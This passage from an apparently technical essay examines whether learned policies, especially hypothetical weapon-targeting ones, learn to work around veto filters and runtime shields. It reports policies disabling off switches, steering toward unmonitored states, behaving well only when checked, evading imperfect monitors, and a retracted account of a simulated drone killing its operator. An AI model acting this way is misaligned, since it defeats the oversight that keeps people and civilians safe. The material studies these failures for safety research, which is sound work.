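Drinkall presents the results as an illustration, and warns that offering so many kinds of strike may have encouraged aggression. The study has no human players for comparison, and its casualty values ignore details such as the time of day. The models' makers have since released much more capable ones. More importantly for drift, nobody had trained these models for targeting, and no veto filter refused any of their choices. The simulations show that the models often chose dual-use targets when nothing stopped them, but not what they would have chosen after a refusal.

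### What would show optimization against a limit

The human cases make it plausible that pressure for results shifts choices toward whatever the rules leave open, such as a cheaper bomb or a faster approval category. They do not establish that anyone used up a casualty limit for its own sake, or that a trained policy would behave the same way. The main gap in all three wars is that the public knows something about the strikes that took place but almost nothing about the alternatives. A strike with 19 expected deaths under a limit of 20 could be the worst of several good options or the only way to hit an important target.

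To tell these apart, investigators would need the expected harm and military advantage of every option planners considered, along with each revision of those estimates. An unusual number of estimates just below the limit would be a warning sign. But planners can produce that pattern by changing the estimate instead of the attack, so investigators would also need independent counts of the dead. Officers said that in Gaza the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths, even when it reviewed a strike.

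A change in the limit would be especially informative if little else changed at the same time. When Israel lowered its limit from 20 to 10 for some strikes in November 2023, officers could have responded by canceling attacks above 10 or by redesigning them. Suppose they had planned to hit a certain kind of target with 15 expected deaths, and under the new limit they found a way to do it with 9. If the military advantage was the same and the better method had been available before, six of the original 15 expected deaths were avoidable. The military has not published the estimates needed for this comparison, and it was also starting to conserve ammunition, which would complicate the result.

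Researchers could run a more controlled experiment on a learned policy, because they can replay identical situations and change only the filter. For example, they could train a policy in a simulation like Drinkall's and then refuse every strike with a casualty value above 20. This filter would block the railway station (30) but allow the port (19) and the bridge (5). If the policy switched from the station to the port when the bridge offered a similar military advantage, it would be choosing avoidable harm just under the limit. Drinkall's simulation doesn't measure military advantage, so researchers would have to add that measure before they could judge whether the harm was avoidable.

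## Whether a policy learns to work around its filter

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

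None of this happened. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* reports that Hamilton soon told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted him, that he "mis-spoke". The scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, even in simulation. He still considered the result "a plausible outcome". Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment originated, according to its article *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023).

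The story is therefore not evidence about any real system. Hamilton also didn't say whether the drone could fire when no answer arrived, and killing the operator would help only if it could. If the drone needed approval to fire, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it unable to earn points. The War Zone asked at the time whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters, and why its trainers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks.

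### Obeying the filter and influencing it

In the five-option example, the policy switched from A to B because the filter refused A. The policy did not affect the filter, and the filter applied its rule correctly. Hamilton's imaginary drone, by contrast, removed the obstacle between its proposal and the strike.

A policy can also change the information its filter receives. For example, a delivery robot might have a speed limiter that engages whenever a camera detects a pedestrian. If training rewards fast deliveries, the robot may learn to drive at exactly the permitted speed near people, which is the best action the limiter allows. But it may also learn to drive close behind vans, which hide pedestrians from the camera, so the limiter seldom engages. The limiter still applies the same rule, but to wrong information about whether pedestrians are nearby. The robot doesn't need to intend to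 deceive, because training makes following vans more likely if those trips happen to finish sooner.

If a policy learns to work around its veto filter, the filter would be less reliable in use than in testing. Suppose testers find that a filter wrongly permits 2% of unlawful proposals in randomly chosen situations. If training leads the policy into the situations behind those errors ten times as often as chance would, the filter will wrongly permit about 20% of the policy's unlawful proposals.

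A policy can learn to work around its filter only if the filter, or something that behaves like it, affects its training. If engineers train the policy without a filter, fix its parameters and then add the filter, the policy cannot have learned how the filter responds. It may still make harmful choices among the attacks the filter permits.

### A model of modified actions

In the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the machine always carries out the action its policy selects. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped that assumption by adding an action-selection function, written here as F(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the machine executes action a in situation s when its policy is π. Without a filter, F(a | π, s) equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy selects a.

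For a filter that removes forbidden actions and leaves the policy to choose among the rest, the function is

F(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if a is in the permitted set, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. Suppose a policy selects A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the filter forbids only A. Then Z is 0.4, and the machine executes B 75% of the time and C 25%. If the policy always selects A, Z is zero and the formula breaks down, so the designers must specify a fallback, such as holding fire.

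The function takes the whole policy as an input, not just the current proposal, so it can also represent a supervisor who examines the inside of a neural network or tests the policy in a simulator before allowing it to act.

Langlois and Everitt identify two incentives that can arise when interventions reduce reward. An "adversarial state incentive" favors steering toward situations where the filter interferes less, for example by avoiding oversight or disabling an off switch. An "adversarial policy incentive" favors proposals that do not trigger an intervention at the current step.

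The second name can make harmless behavior sound sinister. A policy that stops proposing A because the filter always blocks it is responding to this incentive, and most engineers would welcome that. But a policy is also responding to the same incentive if its internal structure looks harmless to an inspector because training rewarded that appearance.

### Why some learning methods ignore the filter

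Whether training produces these incentives depends on the learning method. Q-learning, one of the oldest, keeps a table with an estimate of the total future reward for every action in every situation. After each step, it adjusts the entry for the action that the machine actually executed, moving it toward

R + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest estimate in the table for any action there. That term assumes the policy will be free to take its best action next time, even if a filter will block it.

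Suppose a route leads to a situation where attack A would earn 10 points, but the filter blocks A and the weapon holds fire. Q-learning still values the route as if the 10 points were available. Its estimates never include the points lost to future interventions, so it does not learn to favor routes with less oversight. Langlois and Everitt proved that the method converges to the policy that would be best if there were no filter.

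Other methods maximize reward directly. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many variants of a policy, adds up the reward each one earns, and moves toward the variants with the highest totals. The route to A earns nothing if the filter blocks the attack, so the method moves away from it. Any behavior that prevents a reward-reducing intervention raises the total, whether the policy proposes lawful attacks or avoids the filter's sensors.

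The proof for Q-learning requires the machine to execute every action in every situation again and again, including the forbidden ones, which a strict veto would prevent. If the filter always blocks A, the table's entry for A stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the policy will settle on B, because it has received B's 9 points. It will appear to have taken the filter into account, although it has only failed to learn what A is worth.

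Q-learning can ignore a filter or adapt to it, depending on which action the training software records. If the software records the proposed action A together with the zero reward for holding fire, Q-learning will learn that proposing A is worth nothing. Langlois and Everitt point out that it then treats the intervention as part of the environment.

### Four learning methods under one supervisor

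Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a tiny artificial world with an imperfect supervisor. They designed the reward so that an exploit earned one point more than doing the task properly. They ran each of four training methods 100 times, for ten million steps per run. Within each method, all 100 runs ended with the same policy.

Two of the methods were versions of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using a particular next action instead of the best one. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy would select, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action the machine executes after any intervention.

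| Learning method | What the trained policy did | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Kept proposing the exploit, and the supervisor caught it every time | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Moved to where no oversight applied and used the exploit there | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Behaved well only when checked | Just under 3 |

Doing the task properly under supervision would have earned a reward of about 2. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa did this at first but moved away from it with further training, even though their scores fell. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward but needed orders of magnitude more training data.

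Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa scored worst, but Langlois and Everitt say they are arguably the best methods here because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The evolution strategy behaved well under inspection, which hid the same flaw. A veto log with few refusals could be misleading for the same reason.

Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In another small world, a policy could drink whisky on its way to a goal, which earned a little reward but made most of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, because they estimated rewards as if they would still control those moves. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. But in a third world, where a supervisor could halt the policy unless it disabled an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two disabled it. A learning method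 that ignores a legal filter might therefore also fail to protect its machine's controls from damage, unless engineers record the two kinds of interference differently.

The experiment shows that the learning method can determine how a policy responds to oversight, but it does not show how often real policies evade oversight. The artificial worlds contained only a few situations, so the first three methods could keep a separate table entry for each action in each situation. A targeting policy would meet too many situations for a table, so it would use a neural network to generalize between them. The convergence proofs do not cover neural networks.

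Langlois and Everitt also cite earlier work in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter supervising it. A legal veto filter has written rules, but it usually relies on trained recognition software for its facts, and the earlier work is relevant to that software.

### Interruptions that leave no trace on the policy

The theory grew out of research on off switches. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward for outdoor work, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its owner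 considers the outdoor job more important.

One of their proofs shows how this happens. A machine can repeat a safe action worth 0.9 per step, or one worth 1 per step that exposes it to interruption. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first action is worth 1.8 in total, and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75, so a policy that maximizes its reward repeats the first action forever and can't be interrupted again.

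Orseau and Armstrong call a method safely interruptible if the policy it learns eventually acts as though no further interruption will occur. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa lacks it but gains it with a small change. The proofs require interruptions to fail occasionally during learning, at a rate that shrinks toward zero, so that the machine keeps exploring. Engineers could accept that in a simulator, where a missed veto harms nobody, but not with a live weapon. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the goal as learning a policy that would collect the most reward if interruptions stopped permanently.

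Safe interruptibility is a good goal when the reward is right, and Orseau and Armstrong assume that it is. If the reward is misspecified, safe interruptibility preserves the mistake. A safely interruptible targeting policy would have no incentive to evade its filter, but it would keep preferring attack A however often the filter refused it. If the filter later failed or someone switched it off, the policy would carry out A.

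Researchers also disagreed about which methods ignore interventions. Off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy while the machine follows another, whereas on-policy methods learn about the policy in use. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced the off-switch and whisky worlds, used this distinction to explain why methods respond differently to interventions. But Virtual Sarsa ignores interventions even though it is on-policy. To predict how a method will respond, engineers therefore need to know what quantity it optimizes and which actions it records, not just whether it is on-policy.

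### Neural networks under filters and overrides

The older theory does not cover many modern systems. Large networks often learn by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt found that one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, behaved differently from the other four methods they tested, and left a precise account to future work.

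Research on robot control suggests that networks trained under a filter usually take it into account. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Engineers can treat such a filter as part of the policy's environment or build it into the policy as a final step. Under mild assumptions, both approaches have the same optimal values. In both, the network learns from the rewards that the corrected actions earn.

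These filters also hide information from the learner. If several unsafe proposals all lead to the same safe action, they earn the same reward, so the network can't learn which of them were closer to being safe. A common remedy is to reduce the reward in proportion to the size of the correction. Several studies found that this improved learning, but it also rewards the policy directly for avoiding intervention. That should produce safer proposals if the filter is correct, but if the filter makes predictable errors, it also rewards proposals that the filter wrongly allows.

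According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), on-policy methods must learn from the action the network proposed, while off-policy methods can use either the proposed or the filtered action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise recommends recording the safe action only with off-policy methods. The filter is therefore part of the environment in on-policy training, the same arrangement that made even Q-learning account for interventions. A policy trained this way may also come to depend on the filter. These studies examine how well networks learn under a filter but do not measure whether they exploit its mistakes.

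*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applied the modified-action model to a neural network that steered a simulated drone through traffic. The network had a memory because its sensors often lost track of other aircraft. During training, a supervisor sometimes took over for up to 20 steps. The researchers excluded those steps when they updated the network's choice of actions, so it did not get credit or blame for the supervisor's maneuvers.

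The researchers then compared pairs of flights that started identically, one with an override and one without. In 15% of the pairs, the interrupted drone collided after the network regained control, while the uninterrupted drone did not collide. The network's memory was part of the cause. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an uninterrupted one, without changing the drone's position, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after an override made the problem worse. With three redesigned networks that received a signal about overrides, the share of such pairs fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%.

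An override can therefore cause harm after it ends, even if the policy has not learned to resist it. The experiment provides little evidence about evasion, because the training overrides began at random times and the drone could not avoid them by flying differently. A legal filter intervenes in response to what the policy proposes, so a policy could learn to anticipate it. The override signal helps a network recover, but it also lets the network detect when someone is intervening. Conrad and colleagues used a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and only one person took part in their human trials.

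### Evidence from language models

Evidence of evasion is stronger for language models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained against imperfect monitors learned to evade them, and that less accurate simulated monitors worked better when their errors were uncorrelated. This suggests that engineers need to know both a veto filter's overall error rate and whether a policy could learn to predict its errors.

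A model might act on its beliefs about its scorer even if it never encountered a particular filter in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for this by teaching a model that its grader favors one behavior and its users prefer another, then observing which one it adopts. If the model were taught only about the grader, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might assume that users prefer the same behavior. According to the paper, the same approach could measure other tendencies that are hard to test because a model may behave differently when it recognizes an evaluation.

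Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, found behavior in a large language model similar to that of the policy that behaved well only when checked. They gave the model, Kimi K2.6, traits that included a strong goal of helping people, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following company rules that limited its help. Before this training, the model's average rate of following the rules in three test settings was 1 to 18 percentage points higher when it was monitored than when it was not. Afterward, the rate was 43 to 95 points higher when it was monitored.

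Every training episode was monitored, so a model that always followed the rules would have earned the same reward as one that followed them only under monitoring. The evolution strategy, by contrast, earned more by behaving well only when checked. If a veto filter were active in every training episode, the rewards would similarly not show how the policy behaves without it.

The gap depended largely on the implanted traits. After the same training, a comparison model without them showed no gap in two of the three settings and only some in the third. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models. Training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had begun to shrink, so it might have closed with more training.

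These results do not transfer directly to a targeting policy, which might take in only sensor readings and could not then reason about a monitor as a language model can. But it could still learn to do what the delivery robot did. That requires only that the filter's approval be regularly linked to certain situations and that the policy's reward fall when the filter refuses. It is unclear how often training would find such a link, because public experiments do not appear to have tested a legal filter with known blind spots in this way.

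Awareness of oversight can also lead to cooperation. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a language-model agent could act alone or take a small penalty to ask for oversight. In all ten training runs, it learned to ask on at least 97.9% of risky steps. On safe steps, the average rate of asking fell from between 40% and 50% to less than 10%, because asking there brought the penalty without preventing any harm.

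The agent learned to ask because unsafe actions lowered its reward. If the reward had not counted the harm, asking at a risky step would only have lowered the reward, and the same training would probably have taught the agent to stop asking there too. A targeting policy whose reward left out such harm would gain nothing by seeking a check on a lawful but needlessly harmful attack.

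## Runtime shields and what they guarantee

A runtime shield is a filter that blocks or replaces actions while a system operates. The legal filters described so far mostly judge one proposal at a time, but a decision can make a violation unavoidable long before the violation happens. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge. Engineers who build shields therefore calculate in advance which situations still allow the system to avoid a violation.

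### How engineers build a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out a widely used method. Engineers first write a rule, such as "the tank never overflows", in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. They also write a simplified model of the environment that lists what could happen after each action. The model can be crude as long as it includes everything that could really happen.

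A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. It first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment could force the system into a marked one, until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the "winning region", where the system can always follow the rule. The shield permits an action only if every state that could follow is in that region.

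A hot-water tank, for example, holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter per second flows out, and 1 to 2 liters per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. A policy learns to operate the valve with as little energy as possible. If it opens the valve at 93 liters, the level can rise by at most 6 liters, to 99, before the valve may close again. At 94 liters, the level could reach 100, so the shield keeps the valve closed. The 93-liter limit follows from the rule and the model, so nobody had to write it.

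Such a shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, according to the model, the action could make a violation unavoidable. In the tank and in a simulated car, policies learned faster with a shield than without one, and the shielded car never crashed. However, the policy may still propose forbidden actions after training, so the shield has to stay on.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main downside of shields. Their calculation counts any behavior outside the model as a win for the system, so the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model.

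### Three ways to correct an action

A safety filter typically has a monitor that measures risk, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when and how to intervene. Researchers have paid relatively little attention to that mechanism, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), but it affects which permitted action the system takes.

Suppose a vehicle may drive at up to 30 km/h, and its policy proposes speeds spread evenly between 0 and 50. Engineers could use any of these corrections:

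- Masking blocks forbidden actions in advance, so the policy can only choose speeds up to 30.
- Replacement swaps a forbidden action for a backup. If the backup is a full stop, the vehicle stops in 40% of cases.
- Projection moves a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one, so the vehicle drives at exactly 30 in 40% of cases.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares replacement, masking and projection on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. All three kept the system safe. Replacement is fairly simple to build, yet it performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Masking requires a fast way to find most of the permitted actions. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the options are separate choices, such as different targets.

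Projection looks like the worst choice for a targeting policy, because the filter itself would produce the nearest unblocked strategy. It would replace each refused attack with the most similar permitted one, even if the policy had never trained with the filter. Arkin's governor also modifies attacks, but it searches for the version with the least expected harm.

### The optimality theorem

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough safety filter causes no long-run loss in performance compared with the best policy that is always safe. Engineers often assume that such filters make a policy worse at its task.

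They start from a set of failure states that the system must never enter. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and let the permitted set P(s) contain the actions that are certain to keep the system in Ω. A filter φ takes the action a that the policy proposes in state s and returns the action to carry out. It is perfect if

- φ(s, a) is in P(s) for every proposal a;
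- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in P(s).

The first condition makes the filter safe. The second makes it "least restrictive", since it never changes an action that was already safe.

With a perfect filter, the system stays in Ω whatever the policy proposes, both during training and afterward. Any learning algorithm that reliably converges without the filter also converges with it. The main result is that, for every s in Ω,

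V_φ(s) = V_P(s),

where V_φ is the highest total reward that a policy can expect when it acts through the filter, and V_P is the highest that any policy limited to permitted actions can expect. If training gets a policy within some small amount ε of the best result under the filter, the policy is also within ε of the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter.

The proof depends on the two conditions. Across all possible proposals, the filter outputs every permitted action and nothing else, so choosing the best proposal at each step is equivalent to choosing the best permitted action.

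Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the reward nor the environment's behavior changes over time. An enemy who adapts would violate the last assumption.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The car had at least 40 sensor readings, too many to calculate the safe states exactly, so the researchers trained two approximate filters.

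One filter used a learned estimate of whether an action was safe. Some violations still occurred, but fewer than with two comparison methods that had no filter. The other filter simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop. With this filter, no violations occurred in five training runs per task. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the comparison methods.

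### What the theorem means for a wrong reward

The theorem holds for any bounded reward, including a misspecified one. A perfect filter therefore keeps the system out of the failure states however badly the designers chose the reward. But the optimality result also applies to a misspecified reward, so the filter does not stop the policy from maximizing that reward within the permitted set. In the five-option example, B is the permitted option with the highest reward, so a fully trained policy can still collect B's 9 points.

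Oh and colleagues recommend training and operating a policy with the most permissive safety filter available, which makes sense if the reward is right. Suppose the filter in the example instead refused every option whose harm was more than half its reward. It would then refuse B, and the policy would choose C. This stricter filter is worse by the theorem's standard because the reward would fall from 9 to 8, but the intended value would rise from 0 to 6. But designers would have to know where to set the stricter limit, and if they knew that much about the omitted harm, they could probably correct the reward instead.

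In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to move a simulated point along a line. The point had to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward was highest at −2 and 2. When the point started from a state from which it could stay within these limits, the policy never crossed them. The researchers write that it "rides the feasibility boundary", meaning that it stays at the edge of the states from which it can still brake in time. Its total reward was −220.6, almost equal to the −219.4 of the mathematically best controller.

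The researchers deliberately created this conflict, so the policy behaved as they intended. A misspecified reward that was highest outside the permitted set would also push a policy to leave that set. The filter in this experiment was a trained network, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the optimality theorem provides no guarantee for such a filter.

### Policies that cooperate with their filter

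In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested filters in a competitive game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with the filter on, and kept the filter on during the games.

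In simulation, this policy won 76.5% of its games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. The best of eight rivals won 56.0%. The policy's rating on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, was 139, and the runner-up's was 37. Wu and colleagues also measured each policy's losses minus its wins against its toughest opponent in the tournament. The difference was 11% of games for the policy trained with the filter and 54% to 75% for the others.

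Four of the rivals used the same filter but had trained without it. Adding it afterward raised their rates of safe play by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4. They kept proposing unsafe moves, which the filter interrupted. In another version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter afterward cut the strongest rival's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%.

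The policy trained with the filter learned to "cooperate with the filter" by using tactics that avoided unnecessary interventions. It also developed feints and sudden stops earlier in training. The researchers think this happened because the filter braked or steadied the robot near danger, so the policy could use its practice to learn to win. On real hardware, the robot reached the line in seven of ten attacks against a human defender and held off a human attacker in seven of ten defenses. The best rival succeeded in five attacks and six defenses, a small difference over ten trials each.

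Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit in a driving task like the circle test above. The average reward was 19.20 when the policy trained through the filter and 8.96 when it did not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a more direct method, an extra training term called "anticipation loss" that moves the policy's proposals closer to the actions the filter would choose.

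Cooperation in this sense means pursuing the reward efficiently within the filter's limits. A filter that keeps interrupting a policy also slows its pursuit of a bad objective, and training with the filter removes this accidental safeguard. A targeting policy with a misspecified reward would probably get better at finding permitted attacks that score well, so the filter would intervene less often.

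The robot games did not test this, because winning was the designers' goal. The filter was also far from perfect, with a safe-play rate of 90.0%. Wu and colleagues proved a version of the optimality result for games, but it requires that the filters be perfect and that both players commit to safe moves, which an enemy in war would not do.

### Collision rules for ships

The closest measured case of a legal shield comes from shipping. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) enforced the international collision regulations (COLREGS) on learned policies that steered a simulated container ship. When two ships are on a collision course, these rules determine which must give way and which must keep its course and speed. If the other ship fails to follow the rules, a last-minute emergency maneuver takes priority.

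The researchers wrote the rules in temporal logic, and their program masked every action it could not verify as compliant. To detect emergencies, the program calculated every position the other ship could reach within its speed and acceleration limits. The researchers trained ten policies of each type on simulated encounters and tested them on several hundred others.

| Training | Shield during testing | Goal reached | Trips with a collision | Rule violations per trip | Steps under emergency control |
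|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | n/a |
| Reward with a penalty based on the rules | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | n/a |
| Basic reward | Yes | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 10.06% |
| Reward with a penalty based on the rules | Yes | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 9.96% |
| Same penalty, with the shield on | Yes | 86.3% | 0 | 0 | 6.18% |

With the shield, policies complied fully. Those trained with it performed modestly worse than the best unshielded policies, reaching their goal 4.4 percentage points less often and taking 19% longer per trip on average. Policies that were given the shield only after training failed in more than half of their trips. The last column counts only emergency maneuvers, so it understates how often the shield limited a policy's choice.

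The late shield lowered the success rate much less in 49 encounters taken from real traffic records off the US coast. Policies with the basic reward reached their goal in 83.1% of these encounters without the shield and 78.3% with it. Policies trained with the shield reached their goal in 78.2%, so training with it made no measurable difference. These encounters were less dangerous than the invented ones and required fewer emergency maneuvers, which suggests that how much a late shield lowers the success rate depends on how often it has to act.

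This is good evidence that a shield can enforce written law on a learned policy, but all of it comes from simulations in which the program always had the other ship's exact position. The researchers proved compliance with the rules as they formalized them. They observed no collisions, but did not prove that none could occur. They also did not report how close the ships came, so it is hard to judge from the results whether the policy made lawful but needlessly risky choices.

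Even these rules needed interpretation, so the researchers had to choose numbers. For example, they required an avoiding turn to change the ship's heading by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. They also limited every encounter to two ships. With three, the rules can require a ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn away for another, and they do not specify how to resolve the conflict. Krasowski and Althoff concluded that nobody can verify compliance in such cases until regulators clarify the rules.

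### Why targeting law is harder to shield

A shield could enforce some military limits well. If a commander approves an area and a period for an operation, engineers can write both as exact boundaries, and the shield can block any action that the system could not stop before it crossed a boundary. A weapon also has an easier fallback than a ship, because it can hold fire, which is never an unlawful attack.

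Proportionality and precautions are a worse fit, partly because there is no agreed physical model of the harm. A ship cannot exceed its top speed, so a program can set bounds on everything the ship might do in the next few minutes. There is no comparable limit on how many people may be inside a building, or on what the loss of a power station will do to a town over the following month. If engineers assumed the worst in every case, the shield would refuse almost any attack near buildings. They could use probabilities instead, but the result would then depend on the quality of the estimates and would no longer be a guarantee for each attack. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provably safe methods do not apply without a model that covers everything relevant to safety.

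Learning the filter from data would not fully solve this. Zhang and colleagues' filter needs no model of how the machine moves, but someone still has to supply a formula for harm. When they tested a humanoid robot near a space reserved for people, the formula measured how far any part of the robot entered that space, but not the force of an impact or the injury it might cause.

Designers of shields for cars and robots often simplify the task by aiming only for "legal safety", which does not count violations that other parties make unavoidable. Targeting law leaves less room for this exclusion because, under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker still owes civilians the same duties when an enemy unlawfully hides among them.

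A shield also needs a precise set of forbidden states. For the simulated car, Oh and colleagues defined failure as coming within 2 centimeters of an obstacle. Proportionality has no such threshold, and no sensor can measure the military advantage it depends on. Ship designers can resolve a doubt about the rules by making the ship turn a little further, which takes some extra time, but a stricter casualty limit may mean giving up attacks that many commanders consider lawful and necessary.

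The choice of casualty limit matters more for an optimized policy than for human planners. If designers set the shield's limit at the highest level that reasonable commanders would accept, human planners might come close to it only occasionally. A policy whose reward rises with the scale of an attack would tend to plan attacks near the limit whenever it could, and the shield would permit all of them.

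## Constraints applied in training, compared with runtime shields

A shield limits what a policy can do without changing the policy itself. Engineers can also apply a constraint during training, so that the policy learns to avoid the harm. This requires no extra software in the finished weapon. However, a training constraint usually limits the average harm over many decisions, while a veto filter checks every action.

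### Maximizing reward under a budget

The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. Each action earns a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be the expected civilian harm, or 1 for a broken rule and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is a budget that the designers choose.

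A common method turns the budget into a price. It uses the Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the number of reward points that the policy loses for each unit of cost. The designers don't have to choose it. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

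λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. If the policy goes over budget, the price rises. If it stays under budget, the price falls, possibly to zero.

Once training has settled, the multiplier λ is the rate at which the policy's reward would rise if the designers relaxed the limit slightly. For example, if λ is 0.5, raising the limit from 10 to 10.1 would add about 0.05 to the reward.

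The best policy also satisfies

λ(J_C(π) − d) = 0,

so either the multiplier is zero or the policy spends its budget exactly. A multiplier of zero means that a slightly larger budget would bring no extra reward. Whenever extra harm does bring extra reward, the best policy uses its whole allowance. The price adjustment pushes in the same direction, because harm becomes cheaper whenever the policy causes less of it than the budget allows.

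Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, helped make this a standard test. In the experiments published with it, robots had a limit of 25 units of cost per run, and those trained with a multiplier tended to finish close to 25 because training did not reward them for going lower.

### An average budget allows individual violations

A limit on average harm can permit an attack that a filter would refuse. In the five-option example, suppose the designers remove the filter and instead limit the expected harm to 5 per decision. The policy then earns the most reward by choosing C three times out of four and A, the attack that the filter refused, the rest of the time. Its average harm is exactly 5.

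| Limit | What the best policy chooses | Average reward | Average harm | Average intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | B always | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Budget of 5 only | C 75%, A 25% | 8.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Filter and budget of 5 | C 57%, B 43% | 8.4 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Budget of 2 only | C always | 8 | 2 | 6 |

On average, the budget of 5 serves the intended objective much better than the filter does. But the law applies to each attack separately, so three careful attacks do not make the fourth one lawful. A real policy could produce the same mix without choosing at random, by being careful in some situations and very harmful in others. Adding the filter removes A with almost no loss of reward.

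The multiplier can show that a budget is too loose. With the budget of 5 and no filter, λ is 1/6, so the policy accepts another unit of harm for a sixth of a reward point, although the designers in the example value a unit of harm at a full point. If they fixed λ at 1 and dropped the budget, the policy would maximize R − H, as intended, and would always choose C. This works only for harms counted in H. If H includes deaths but not the loss of a town's water, no value of λ penalizes the loss of water.

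Designers could instead set the cost at 1 for each unlawful attack and the budget at zero. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of exactly zero would mean no unlawful attacks. In theory, this is as strict as a veto. But training finds only approximate solutions, and a policy that averages 0.001 still makes one unlawful attack per thousand decisions. The designers would also need a program that recognizes unlawful attacks in the simulator, and writing it would be most of the work of building the filter.

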